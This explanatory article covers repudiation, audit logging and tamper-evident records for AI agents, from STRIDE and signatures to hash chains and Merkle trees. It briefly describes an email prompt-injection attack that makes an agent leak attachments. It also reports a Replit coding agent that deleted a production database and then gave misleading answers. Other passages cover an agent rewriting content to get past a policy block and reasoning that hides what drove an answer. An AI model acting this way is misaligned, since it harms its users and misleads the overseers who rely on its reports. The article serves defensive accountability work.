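# Repudiation, audit logging and traceability for AI models and agents

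## What is repudiation, and what changes when a model acts instead of a user?

In computer security, repudiation is the threat that someone denies an action and no other party can prove that it happened or who did it. For example, a clerk might delete a file and blame a colleague, or a customer might place an order and later deny having placed it. Such denials become a security problem when the system has not kept evidence that would settle the dispute. Non-repudiation is the opposite property, meaning that other parties hold evidence that would disprove a denial.

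Repudiation is one of six kinds of threat in STRIDE, a checklist engineers use while designing a system. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) presented it to Microsoft's product teams in *The Threats To Our Products*. The letters stand for spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering (altering data), repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). According to *20 Years of STRIDE*, the paper ran in an internal Microsoft journal and was not publicly available for more than a decade. The best-known example of repudiation, from Shostack (2007) in *STRIDE chart*, is a person who says "I didn't send that email." Adam Shostack, who taught the method at Microsoft, disliked the word "repudiation". In another post on Microsoft's security blog, he wrote that "denial" would be plainer, but that STDIDE would make a poor acronym.

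Definitions of non-repudiation vary. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 magazine article, describes it as users being unable to act and later deny it. No system literally achieves that, since anyone can deny anything. Microsoft's *threat modeling tool threats* page is better because it describes the problem as a user denying an action when other parties have no way to prove otherwise. The evidence therefore has to convince those other parties. A firm may be certain of what happened and still be unable to convince an outsider who trusts neither side. *Right to History* (2026), a paper on AI agents, also separates the problem of knowing what happened from the problem of proving it to third parties.

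Kohnfelder and Garg list three ways a user can make an action deniable: avoiding the logging of an important event, acting under someone else's identity, or altering the log afterwards. The classic remedies are, respectively, to record the event, establish who is acting, and protect the record. For messages they add signatures, because they say a message becomes deniable when it is unsigned and the recipient accepts it without checking for a signature. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Repudiation (STRIDE)* page divides this protection in two, because a sender can deny having sent a message and a recipient can deny having received it.

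### What a hash and a signature prove

A hash is a short fingerprint of data. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 256 bits, and changing one character of the file gives completely different bits. With a sound hash function, nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash. If a firm gives an auditor the hash of a document on Monday and produces a document with that hash on Friday, the auditor knows that it is the same document. The hash doesn't show who wrote the document, because anyone can compute a hash. It must also be stored where the firm can't change it, because someone who can replace both the file and the stored hash can change the file without being detected.

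A digital signature ties a message to a key. The signer keeps a secret key *sk* and publishes a matching public key *pk*. To sign a message *m*, the signer's software computes the hash *H(m)* and combines it with the secret key: *s* = Sign(*sk*, *H(m)*). Anyone can then run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if *s* came from that secret key and *m* has not changed since. Two people who share a single secret can instead use it to compute an authentication code for each message. This is enough to convince each other, but not a third party, because either of them could have produced the code. A signature also convinces a third party because the recipient has only the public key and could not have forged it.

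A valid signature proves that a particular key signed a particular message, which a program can check mathematically. It doesn't show whether the message is true, whether the signer left other things unsigned, or, unless somebody else vouches for the time, when the message was signed. Most importantly, it doesn't show that a person is legally bound by the message. That takes further evidence that the key was hers, that nobody had stolen it, and that the law treats the signing as her act. Engineers who talk of non-repudiation usually mean the mathematical claim, but readers easily take it as the legal one. The gap between the two was often small when people did their own signing. It is much wider when software holds an employee's credentials and signs all day on her behalf, because checking the signature can't distinguish what she wanted from what the software did.

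### From a user to an agent

A trained model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and a program that applies them to an input. One run from input to output is called an inference. A language model's inference produces only text. An agent is a model run in a loop by software, called the harness, that can act on this text. The harness sends the model a task and a list of tools. The model's output may contain a tool call, such as a request to email a given attachment to a given address. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the next input and runs the model again, repeating this until the task ends.

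An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose authority it acts. The provider develops or serves the model, and the deployer puts it to use and usually runs the harness. The principal may not be watching while the agent acts. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue of threats from a software security non-profit, describes agents as often working for a user outside any session the user has open.

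STRIDE assumed that a user acts and a system keeps the record. With an agent, the harness carries out the action and usually writes the log too. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) starts from the premise that the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes the records and may also sign them. That party's signature would show that no outsider had altered the log, but not whether the team had left anything out. Kohnfelder and Garg described a related problem, the rogue administrator, whose "godlike powers" leave a product's makers very little they can do. They listed it among the threats that software alone cannot fully address. Every deployer has the same kind of power over its own agent's log.

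### One email and several denials

Suppose an employee of an engineering firm asks the firm's agent to tidy up the correspondence on a project. While doing so, the agent emails a confidential drawing to an outside address, and a month later a competitor has it. The employee says she never asked for any email. The firm says the model misbehaved. The provider says its model never generated a request to send the email. A contractor who supplied training examples for the firm's customised version says his data were clean. The owner of the outside address says nothing arrived. When asked, the agent writes that it sent the drawing to the client, as instructed.

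The employee may well be telling the truth. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes an attack in which hidden text in an email thread turns a request to summarise the thread into an instruction to send earlier messages and attachments to an outsider. In that case, "my agent did it" is true. But she could mean two different things by it. If she denies giving any instruction, a trustworthy record of her prompt would settle the matter. If she admits the instruction but denies that it covered this email, even a perfect log of the run would not settle it, because the dispute is about how much authority she gave the agent.

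When the firm says "the model did it", it admits the event but shifts responsibility to the model. The claim is usually accurate in that the model's output did contain the request, but the firm chose the tools, set the permissions and wrote the standing instructions. It also holds the record of those instructions.

The provider's denial raises another problem because it may be true but impossible to prove. Unless the provider signed the output, somebody at the firm could have typed the words in the firm's log. Weak evidence makes false accusations as easy as false denials, so an honest provider benefits as much from a checkable record as an honest customer does.

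The contractor poses the traditional repudiation threat, in which a person changes a file and then denies it. The difference is that the harm appears long after the change to the training examples or weights, as model behaviour in somebody else's system.

An agent's own account of its actions has no counterpart in STRIDE. When someone asks an agent whether it sent an email, the model generates an answer from whatever the harness placed in its input, and nothing guarantees that the answer will agree with the log. Sotiropoulos cites a coding agent made by the software company Replit that deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion. An agent doesn't gain from a denial as a thief does, but people who read its account may stop investigating. An agent's confession deserves no more weight than its denial, because the confession may also disagree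 with the log.

An investigator may therefore find no single culprit. *Auditable Agents* (2026) lists five questions an auditor must answer: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. It allows a chain of components as the answer to who was responsible, which is probably the right kind of answer in the email case.

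### How the category reached machine learning

The earliest applications of repudiation to machine learning concerned people who tampered with a model and denied it. *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, a 2020 post on the security blog Embrace The Red, examines threats to Husky AI, a small image classifier that the blog's author had built to recognise huskies. Microsoft's threat-modelling tool automatically proposed 96 threats. The post lists among the more interesting ones an attacker who changes the model file and denies it, with the status "Not mitigated". It suggests signing the model files and storing their hashes, and proposes a later exercise to plant a backdoor in the model and see whether anyone can prove it.

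Embrace The Red's *Machine Learning Attack Series* applies a long-established remedy, system audit logging, to an attacker it calls Mallory. The post configures Linux's built-in auditing service to watch the model file, then copies the file as a test. The resulting log entry contains the time, the user name and the program used. Because Mallory might delete such entries, the post recommends sending them quickly to another machine. The log identifies only an account, and tying that account to Mallory takes more evidence, such as logon times.

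Mauri and Damiani's *STRIDE-AI* (2021) applies non-repudiation to a model's output rather than to a person. It defines non-repudiation for machine learning to mean that no one can deny that a model generated its output. This definition fits a provider's claim that "our model never said that" almost exactly, and it predates the systems that would make the question pressing. But the paper makes little use of it. Its general table assigns threats to seven kinds of data, from requirements and raw data to the model's inferences, and lists repudiation for none of them. Its case study, a system that predicts equipment failures for a European renewable energy company, lists repudiation for four of nine assets: the combined training and validation data, the input data, the model's parameters, and inferences delivered as a stream. The paper doesn't explain why it leaves out inferences delivered in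 batches.

The same case study shows the limits of a signature. Cards at the power stations sign the sensor readings, so nobody can insert false readings undetected. But the company adds the labels after the cards have signed, and these labels tell the model what each reading means. An attacker can therefore corrupt the training data by flipping the labels, and every signature will remain valid.

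In OWASP's catalogue of agent threats, repudiation no longer requires anyone to deny an action. Threat T8, "Repudiation & Untraceability", occurs when insufficient logging or opaque decision-making leaves nobody able to trace or account for an agent's actions. Its three scenarios are a fraudster who manipulates a financial system's records so that transactions go missing, an intruder who triggers security agents in ways that leave little trace, and a regulated business whose faulty logging makes compliance impossible to verify. The third scenario need not involve a lie, but OWASP is right to include it, because a firm with no records cannot clear itself either. The broader definition does, though, make the threat look more like a shortage of logs. OWASP recommends signed, immutable logs, but the T8 entry does not specify who should hold the signing key. If the harness holds it, the firm in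 the email case can sign any version of events it likes.

AIVSS, OWASP's project for scoring the severity of agent weaknesses, has an entry called "Agent Untraceability". According to the entry, agents are hard to trace because they temporarily take on the permissions of whoever triggers them, so one operation runs through several identities and several systems' logs. In one of its examples, attackers use a departed contractor's old access token to plant a backdoor, and the logs show only generic bot names. The entry includes "Repudiation Risk" as a sub-item, which covers actions that investigators cannot attribute to the original agent or user.

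OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026, the short list most practitioners are likely to see, has no entry for repudiation or untraceability. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) give no reason in the launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, but they write that they designed the entries to respond to real incidents, and they attach an incident to most of them. The scoring project's comparison treats untraceability as a secondary aspect of two entries, "Identity & Privilege Abuse" and "Rogue Agents".

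In a December 2025 survey, the scoring project's contributors ranked untraceability low, as a risk whose severity appears only after something else has failed. That probably does not explain why the Top 10 has no entry for it, because they ranked cascading failures low on the same grounds, and cascading failures have an entry. A likelier explanation, though OWASP does not offer it, is that the Top 10 is organised around things that go wrong, and its leaders treat logging as a defence. Sotiropoulos's slides list "Log everything with provenance", that is, with its documented origin, among the mitigations. This is a reasonable way to organise a list for defenders, but it helps them less when the party keeping the log is the one under suspicion.

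The most exact recent definition, which again includes denial, comes from *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026), a paper mainly about fabricated research results that extends its argument to agents. A rule *D* marks which actions count. For each marked action the agent executes, the record must contain an entry binding together the agent's identity, the inputs and outputs observed at the time, and the action's place in the sequence. Afterwards no party, including the agent and its operator, can deny or alter any of these without a verifier rejecting the entry and locating the fault. The guarantee covers what the system logged at the time. Running the model again would prove little, since the same input may give a different output.

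The paper leaves open how to build such a system. Hashes and signatures can largely meet its requirement about altered entries. Its requirement to cover "every action" is harder to meet, because the email must have an entry even when the firm that runs the agent would prefer not to have one.

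## What has to be recorded to reconstruct an inference or an agent run?

A log entry can settle a dispute only if it contains the facts in dispute. In the email case, an entry reading "agent sent email, 14:22" would show that an email went out, but not whether the employee had asked for it, what the attachment was, or whether the model or a person at the firm had written the request. The log needs separate fields for each of these facts, and more fields for an agent run than for a single inference.

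### The fields for one inference

A language model's output depends on its entire input and on several settings that the user never sees, so a record of only the question and the answer leaves out most of what determined the output.

The record should begin with the exact model version, because a provider can change the model behind a product name. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open-source project's common format for monitoring data, has separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered, with "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613" as example values.

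The input starts with the system prompt, which contains the deployer's standing instructions, followed by the user's message and the conversation so far. Many systems also search a document store and add the results to the input. The record must include the text of these documents as the model received it, since somebody may edit a file between the run and the investigation. In the email case, a hidden instruction in one retrieved message might explain the whole incident, and a document number alone wouldn't reveal it.

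The sampling settings determine how the software chooses each token, which is a word or fragment of a word. The model computes a score for every possible next token, and the temperature controls how often the software picks one other than the top-scoring token. At temperature 0 it always picks the top one. Other settings limit the choice to the most likely tokens, and a seed fixes the random numbers used in the draw. The remaining fields to record are the output, the time and the caller, meaning the account or program that sent the request.

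### The fields for an agent run

For each tool call in a run, the record also needs the tool's name, the full arguments and the result. The arguments matter most in the email case, because they contain the recipient's address and the attachment. The result shows whether the mail server accepted the message.

An investigator needs a record of approvals, refusals, retries and hand-offs to other agents, as well as of actions. *Auditable Agents* gives the example of an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the content and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. A log of completed actions would show only one approved email, so an auditor could not tell whether the agent had corrected a mistake or found a way around the rule.

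The technology publisher TechTarget also recommends recording what a human reviewer saw before making a decision, and what they accepted, edited or rejected. In its example, a recruiter approves a candidate after reading an AI-written summary of the interview. The log shows that a person made the decision, but the recruiter may never have seen what the candidate said.

The table below shows a sample record for the email case, with invented values, covering one inference and the tool call that followed. The right-hand column gives the status of each field in OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI as of spring 2026.

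| Field | Sample value | Status in the conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 November 2026, 14:22:07 UTC | On every entry |
| Caller | Employee account `mokafor` | No field |
| Agent and version | `correspondence-agent`, 2.3.1 | Required when available |
| Model requested | `draftsman-large` | Required when available |
| Model that answered | `draftsman-large-2026-09-14` | Recommended |
| System prompt | Full text, 1,140 words | Opt-in |
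| User's message | "Tidy up the correspondence on the harbour project" | Opt-in |
| Retrieved documents | Messages 118 and 121, full text of each | Opt-in; identifier and score suffice |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, seed 100 | Recommended; seed required if the request has one |
| Model's output | Request to call `send_email` | Opt-in |
| Tool name | `send_email` | Recommended |
| Tool arguments | Recipient, subject, body, file `HB-07.pdf` and its hash | Opt-in |
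| Tool result | Mail server accepted the message, with its message number | Opt-in |
| Approval | None requested; rule 14 permits replies to anyone in the thread | No field |
| Earlier attempts | One, which timed out | Error type only |
| Hand-off | None; the employee's request started the run | Link to the calling entry |

### What the OpenTelemetry conventions capture

An OpenTelemetry trace is made of spans. Each span describes one operation, such as a model call or a tool call, with its start and end times and a set of named fields. Spans link to one another, so a viewer can show, for example, that an agent run contained four model calls and that the third led to an email. The conventions for generative AI standardize the field names, so tools from different companies can read the same trace. According to Honeycomb, a monitoring company, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code already fills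 in many of these fields itself, including the conversation identifier, the requested model and the tool name.

Default traces leave out most of the evidence that would matter in a dispute. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises software not to capture instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user opts in, and it also makes tool arguments and results opt-in. A default trace of the email would therefore show that the agent used `send_email` and how long the call took, but not the recipient or the attachment.

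The specification gives sensible reasons for this. The content is often large and sensitive, and storing it can be expensive or conflict with regulations. For production systems, it recommends keeping the content in a separate store with its own access controls and putting a reference in the trace. But the spring 2026 version still listed a common format for those references as future work. It also lets software truncate messages, and lets a deployer's code modify the content before the software records it. So even with content recording switched on, a trace may differ from what the model received.

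TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* points out that the OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions have no field for whether a policy allowed a tool call or a person approved it. TinyFish, which sells AI agents, argues that the format was designed for developers looking for bugs, and the field lists support this. A firm can add its own approval fields, but an outside auditor's software will not be able to interpret them.

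The format is also still changing. OpenTelemetry has moved its *Generative AI semantic conventions* to a separate repository, according to a notice on their page, and TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure vendor, warns against assuming that the field names are final. Anyone who keeps traces for years should store the version of the conventions with the traces.

### Why running the model again cannot replace the record

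A record of the model version, input and settings may not be enough for a firm to regenerate an output. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a test in which Qwen3-235B received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, the most favourable setting for reproducing an output. The model produced 80 different outputs, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

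The cause is that computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. An inference server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The number of other people using the service at that moment can therefore shift a token's score slightly, occasionally enough to change which token scores highest. Every later token is then generated from different text.

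Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, and all 1,000 outputs were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the default software took 26 seconds and the improved deterministic version took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown, about 34%, for the SGLang serving software. Exact repetition is therefore possible, but only if the provider accepted slower inference in advance and the hardware and software have stayed the same, which an investigator can't count on a year later.

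Re-running a model is more useful for checking a recorded output than for recreating a lost one. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a verifier feeds the recorded input and output through a trusted copy of the model, using the same seed, and compares each recorded token with the one the trusted copy would have picked. Over 98% of tokens match, which is close enough to show when a provider has used a cruder version of the model. But a mismatch every hundred tokens or so would make a fresh generation diverge from the original, so the method needs the recorded output.

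Agent runs are harder to reproduce because their environment changes too. A second run of the email task would search an inbox with different contents, and repeating the first run exactly would send the drawing again.

### How complete is a record?

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists auditability among ten principles for managing agent risk (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). *Auditable Agents* aims to make auditability measurable by turning its five audit questions into five dimensions with two metrics each.

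| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Action coverage rate: share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Record fidelity: share of the necessary fields that survive for each recorded action |
| Lifecycle coverage | Phase coverage: share of the run's phases, such as retries and approvals, that the record shows. Gap burden: how much of the run is missing |
| Policy checkability | Decidability rate: share of rules that the record can settle. Detection latency: time from a violation to its discovery |
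| Responsibility attribution | Attribution completeness: share of actions with a full chain back to the person who started them. Chain depth: average length of the recovered chain |
| Evidence integrity | Integrity strength: a four-step scale from no protection to signed entries. Verification cost: time and computing needed to check the record |

Action recoverability has two metrics. Coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and fidelity is the share of required fields that the logged entries contain. Suppose an agent makes ten relevant tool calls, and reconstructing each one takes five fields: tool, arguments, result, time and caller. A log that lists all ten calls but keeps only the tool, time and caller has a coverage rate of 10/10 and a fidelity of 3/5. A log with complete entries for six calls and nothing for the other four has a coverage rate of 6/10 and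 a fidelity of 5/5. A firm that advertises "we log every tool call" is claiming full coverage, but if its log omits the arguments, it may be unable to tell where an agent sent a drawing.

Coverage is also hard to measure, because the denominator is the number of actions that actually took place, and a log with gaps can't supply that number. The paper describes a similar problem with phases, where its metric doesn't distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. It suggests that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might help, but leaves the problem open. Such markers would expose an accidental gap, but they would do little against a firm that controlled the logging software and removed a phase together with its markers.

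The paper's most useful result concerns rules that a program can check, such as "no email to an outside address without prior approval". Checking a log against such a rule has three possible outcomes: complied, violated or undecidable. The outcome is undecidable if any field that the rule requires is absent from every recorded step that could bear on the rule. For instance, if the log has no approval field, compliance with the approval rule is undecidable, and adding more entries without that field doesn't change this.

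The paper itself says this is not a deep result, and it follows almost directly from calling a field "required". The result is useful because it implies that a deployer should first write down the rules it expects to be held to, then work out which fields each rule needs, and only then design the log. Most logs instead record whatever the software happened to emit.

Under the paper's definition, an auditable run must reach a threshold on seven of the ten metrics. The other three measure an audit's speed and cost. The paper gives no guidance on where to set the thresholds, so two firms could both call their agents auditable and mean different things. It also leaves out rules that need judgement, such as a ban on disclosing anything that could identify a customer. Many important disputes will be about such rules, and in those the log can only supply facts. People will still have to decide whether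 the rule was broken.

### What organisations keep in practice

Cloud services have much the same default as the trace conventions. Amazon's Bedrock, which lets customers run models from several providers, doesn't log prompts and responses until the customer turns on invocation logging. A customer who does so only after an incident has no earlier entries in that log.

Logging that is switched on can also miss events. In August 2025 Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio reported a gap in the audit log of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's files on an employee's behalf. The log normally showed which files Copilot had used, but when Korman asked for a summary of a file and told Copilot not to link to it, the log did not show that Copilot had read the file. An employee about to leave for a competitor could have used Copilot to go through confidential documents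 without the log showing it. Microsoft fixed the fault but, according to Korman, told him it did not plan to notify customers.

The case shows why coverage needs testing. The customers had turned on audit logging and had no reason to doubt it. For the period before the fix, a missing entry can't show that nobody read a file through Copilot. An innocent employee therefore can't use the log to clear their name, and a guilty one may have left no entry.

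Outsiders know little about how common such gaps are. The 2025 AI Agent Index, an academic survey of 30 prominent agents, found that most developers share little information about safety, evaluations and effects on society. The index covers only what developers disclose, so a firm that says nothing may still keep excellent logs. *Auditable Agents* reports 617 security findings, 269 of them critical, from a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects. The scan looked for security flaws, mainly tools that accept unchecked input from the model, and did not measure what the projects log, so it supports only the modest conclusion that teams that skip basic security are unlikely to have built careful records.

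### What written reasoning can show

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer or call a tool. This text is worth keeping because the model generated it before anyone had a reason to dispute the action, which makes it better evidence than the account an agent gives when questioned later. It was also part of the input for the tokens that followed. If the reasoning before the email refers to a request for the drawing in message 121, an investigator knows to read that message.

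A model's written reasoning can't be relied on to give the real reason for its output. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., Anthropic, 2025) tested this by slipping hints into multiple-choice questions and looking at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Both models date from early 2025 and newer ones may behave differently, but the experiment shows that a plausible explanation can omit what changed the answer. If the reasoning never mentions a particular message, that is therefore only weak evidence that the message played no part. Some providers also return only a summary of the reasoning, so the investigator sees another model's paraphrase instead of the original text.

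A better test is possible if the complete input, including message 121, was recorded. An investigator can run the same step many times in a sandbox, an isolated copy that sends no real email, and then repeat the runs with message 121 removed. If the model asks to send the drawing in most of the first runs and in none of the second, the message was very probably the cause. The test compares rates, so it works even though individual runs differ.

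### Are ordinary monitoring tools enough?

A modern tracing system can store everything in the sample record, so the many engineering teams who would say they already have all this are largely right, as far as the technology goes. Their monitoring software collects prompts, tool calls and errors, and if something is missing, they can switch on content capture and add a few fields.

Teams often save money on monitoring by sampling, or keeping only some of the traces, and OpenTelemetry's conventions include guidance on fields that help decide which ones to keep. Keeping one trace in a hundred is enough to notice that a service has slowed down, but it is nearly useless for proving what happened in a particular run, because that run's trace was probably discarded.

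*Auditable Agents* also objects that monitoring tools don't address who was responsible or whether anyone has altered the record. A survey it cites, covering 17 such tools, warns that traces may miss links between steps. TechTarget adds that a dashboard can show that an agent completed a step but cannot prove that it should have. No log can prove that by itself, so the record must also include the version of the rule that applied at the time.

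Keeping good records needn't slow an agent down much. *Auditable Agents* describes Aegis, a tool that intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against the deployer's rules and writes a signed entry with the full arguments, the output and the decision. Across 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, whereas a model call typically takes between one and 30 seconds. Aegis recorded which agent made each call but not the full chain of people and agents behind it. The team that wrote the paper also built the tool, and says it has not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system. The timing result doesn't settle how expensive the records are to store or how to handle the privacy problems of keeping them.

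### Recovering evidence when the logs are gone

Sometimes only the agents' final text survives, for example because somebody pasted it into a report. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose implicit execution tracing, a way to work out which of several cooperating agents wrote which part. The tracing has to be in place before the agents write the text.

Each agent receives a secret key, which the software uses to shift the agent's choice of tokens slightly towards a pattern that readers don't notice. The pattern changes with the preceding words, so the agent doesn't favour a fixed set of words that would reveal it. An auditor who holds a register of the keys slides a window along the finished text, scores how well each stretch fits each agent's pattern, and marks a boundary wherever the best-fitting agent changes. In the researchers' tests, shifting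 the token choices made no significant difference to accuracy on two sets of arithmetic and mathematics problems.

Implicit execution tracing attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent, in groups of four to six agents arranged in three different ways. General-purpose language models that guessed from the text alone got 19% to 32% right. A statistical method that compared the text with a profile of each agent, and used no hidden signal, reached 73% to 77%. Two existing watermarking methods, which also hide a signal in the text and were adapted for this task, reached 74% to 84%. Across the nine test settings, implicit execution tracing beat the best method without a hidden signal by about 5 to 12 percentage points.

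Finding the agent at fault is harder, and the results are much worse. Nian and colleagues used a benchmark of failed runs annotated with the agent responsible and the decisive mistake. When the transcripts carried the agents' names, automated methods picked the right agent in 33% to 54% of cases. With the names removed, ordinary methods did so in 0% to 4% of cases and implicit execution tracing in 21.5% to 24.5%. The tracing located the exact step of the mistake in at most 15% of cases. These results might give an investigator a lead, but they are far too unreliable to support an accusation.

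The method also assumes that every agent applies its key honestly, and deliberate removal or forgery of the signal is outside the study's scope. Heavy rewriting erodes the signal. Anyone who holds an agent's key could write new text in that agent's pattern, so the signal would prove little in a dispute with the firm that issued the keys. Because the signal covers only text, it could suggest which agent drafted the covering note to the outside address, but not whether any agent sent it.

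## How can later changes to a log be detected?

A firm can edit the logs it keeps, even when every field is filled in. In the email case, the firm could replace the outside address in its log with the client's a month after the drawing leaked. Cryptography can't prevent this edit, but it can let other people detect it. Engineers call a log with this property tamper-evident. Methods that detect an intruder's changes may not detect changes made by the firm that runs the log.

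### A chain of three actions

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. The hash of entry *i*, whose content is *eᵢ*, is *hᵢ* = H(*eᵢ* ‖ *hᵢ₋₁*), where ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. Suppose the agent took three actions. The hashes here are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:21:40, read message 121 | 0000 | 7c1e |
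| 2 | 14:22:07, emailed `HB-07.pdf` to an outside address | 7c1e | b902 |
| 3 | 14:22:31, archived the thread | b902 | 45fa |

If someone changes the recipient in entry 2 to the client, the hash of that entry becomes, say, 1d6b. Entry 3 still contains the old hash, b902, so a program that recalculates the chain finds the mismatch.

The end of the chain is less secure, because no later entry contains the hash of entry 3. If somebody deletes entries 2 and 3, entry 1 is still a valid chain. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across several organisations, reports this weakness in a test of its own log. The checks caught changes to an entry's identity, model, time, tool or arguments, but did not detect when entries were deleted from the end. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening AI agents' genome designs, explains that the beginning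 of any valid chain is itself a valid chain. A checker therefore needs to get the expected number of entries and the last hash from another source.

A firm that holds the whole chain can also recompute it. After changing entry 2, it can put that entry's new hash, 1d6b, into entry 3, calculate a new hash for entry 3, say 93c0, and present a chain that passes every check. Even with a million entries, this takes an ordinary computer seconds. The only sign of the change is that the last hash is now 93c0 instead of 45fa, and nobody will notice that unless someone outside the firm kept the old hash.

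### Signatures and forward integrity

If the harness signs each entry, or mixes a secret key into each hash, an intruder who can write to the log but doesn't have the key can't recompute the chain. But an intruder who takes over the whole machine will often find the key there.

In 1997, Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed forward integrity, the property that someone who steals today's key should not be able to forge yesterday's entries. The machine achieves this by repeatedly replacing its key and destroying the old one. In the example, it uses a key *k₁* to compute an authentication code for entry 1, then calculates *k₂* = H(*k₁*), erases *k₁* and uses *k₂* for entry 2. After the third entry, only *k₄* is left in its memory. An intruder who breaks in at that point can write false entries from then on, but altering the email entry would require *k₂*, which can't be recovered from *k₄* because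 the hash function can't be reversed. An auditor who kept a copy of *k₁* can derive every later key and check every code.

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that needs little computation, gives a similar guarantee and also stops the intruder from reading earlier entries. Ordinary logging software now offers this kind of protection. For example, syslog-ng's *secure-logging* extension encrypts each record with a key that it uses only once.

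An auditor who holds *k₁* could forge entries as well as check them. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) removes this problem by using public-key cryptography, which lets an auditor verify entries without being able to forge them.

These methods give little protection to a client who suspects the firm itself. Forward integrity relies on the machine erasing its old keys, but a firm that controls the machine can copy *k₁* before the first entry. A firm that holds its own signing key can rewrite the chain and sign it again. The highest level on the integrity scale in *Auditable Agents* is a signed record, which Aegis reaches. The scale has no level for a log that its owner could not rewrite and re-sign.

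### Leaving a checkpoint with someone else

Someone the firm doesn't control has to hold a copy of the latest hash to guard against changes by the firm itself. The firm might send its insurer the last hash and the number of entries every hour. This doesn't reveal the correspondence to the insurer, since a SHA-256 hash is only 32 bytes long and doesn't expose the entries behind it. If the firm later changes any entry covered by that hash, the recalculated hash won't match the insurer's copy.

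The firm can still rewrite whatever it has added since the last checkpoint. If the agent sends the email at 14:22 and the next checkpoint is at 15:00, the firm has 38 minutes to change the entry. More frequent checkpoints shorten this window but can't close it. Someone also has to set up the checkpoints. *BioFirewall*'s current release, for example, provides a way to publish the latest hash outside but leaves the user to find someone to hold it.

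Some organisations hold checkpoints as a service. Under the internet standard RFC 3161, a timestamping authority receives a hash and returns it signed, together with the current time. *NovaFabric* (2026) seals the record of an entire agent run with a signature and one of these timestamps.

A timestamp also makes it harder for a firm to disown a signature by claiming that its signing key was stolen. Without one, nobody could tell whether the signature was made before or after the alleged theft. If an outside service timestamped the signature a month before the reported theft, the claim is much harder to believe.

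### Proving that one entry is in a large log

A hash chain is an awkward way to prove that a checkpoint covers a particular entry. The firm has to supply every later entry up to the checkpoint, or at least its hash, so that the auditor can recalculate the chain. For the first entry in a log of 1,048,576 entries, the hashes alone take up about 34 megabytes.

A Merkle tree reduces this to 640 bytes. The software hashes every entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating the pairing until one hash remains, called the root. Eight entries give eight hashes, then four, then two, then the root. The firm lodges the root as its checkpoint.

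To prove that entry 8 is in the tree, the firm gives the auditor the entry and three hashes: the hash of entry 7, the combined hash of entries 5 and 6, and the combined hash of entries 1 to 4. The auditor hashes entry 8, combines the result with each of the three hashes in that order, and compares the final value with the lodged root. If they match, entry 8 was in the log when the firm lodged the root. To fake a match, the firm would have to find a different entry that leads to the same root, which is infeasible with a sound hash function.

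Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs a proof of 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. The auditor doesn't see any other entry, which matters if the log includes work for other clients.

A similar short proof shows that today's tree contains all of last week's entries in the same order, with new entries only at the end. An auditor who kept last week's root can therefore confirm, without reading the log, that no earlier entry has been changed or removed.

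### Transparency logs and SCITT

A firm can get around private checkpoints by keeping two logs from the start, one containing the outside address and the other the client's. It gives its insurer checkpoints from the first log and its client checkpoints from the second, and each log passes every check. This is called equivocation, and it is discovered only if the insurer and the client compare hashes.

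A transparency log makes equivocation much harder, because everybody checks against the same published Merkle tree. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates browsers use to check which public key belongs to which website. Companies that issue certificates submit them to these logs, so a website's owner can look for certificates it never ordered.

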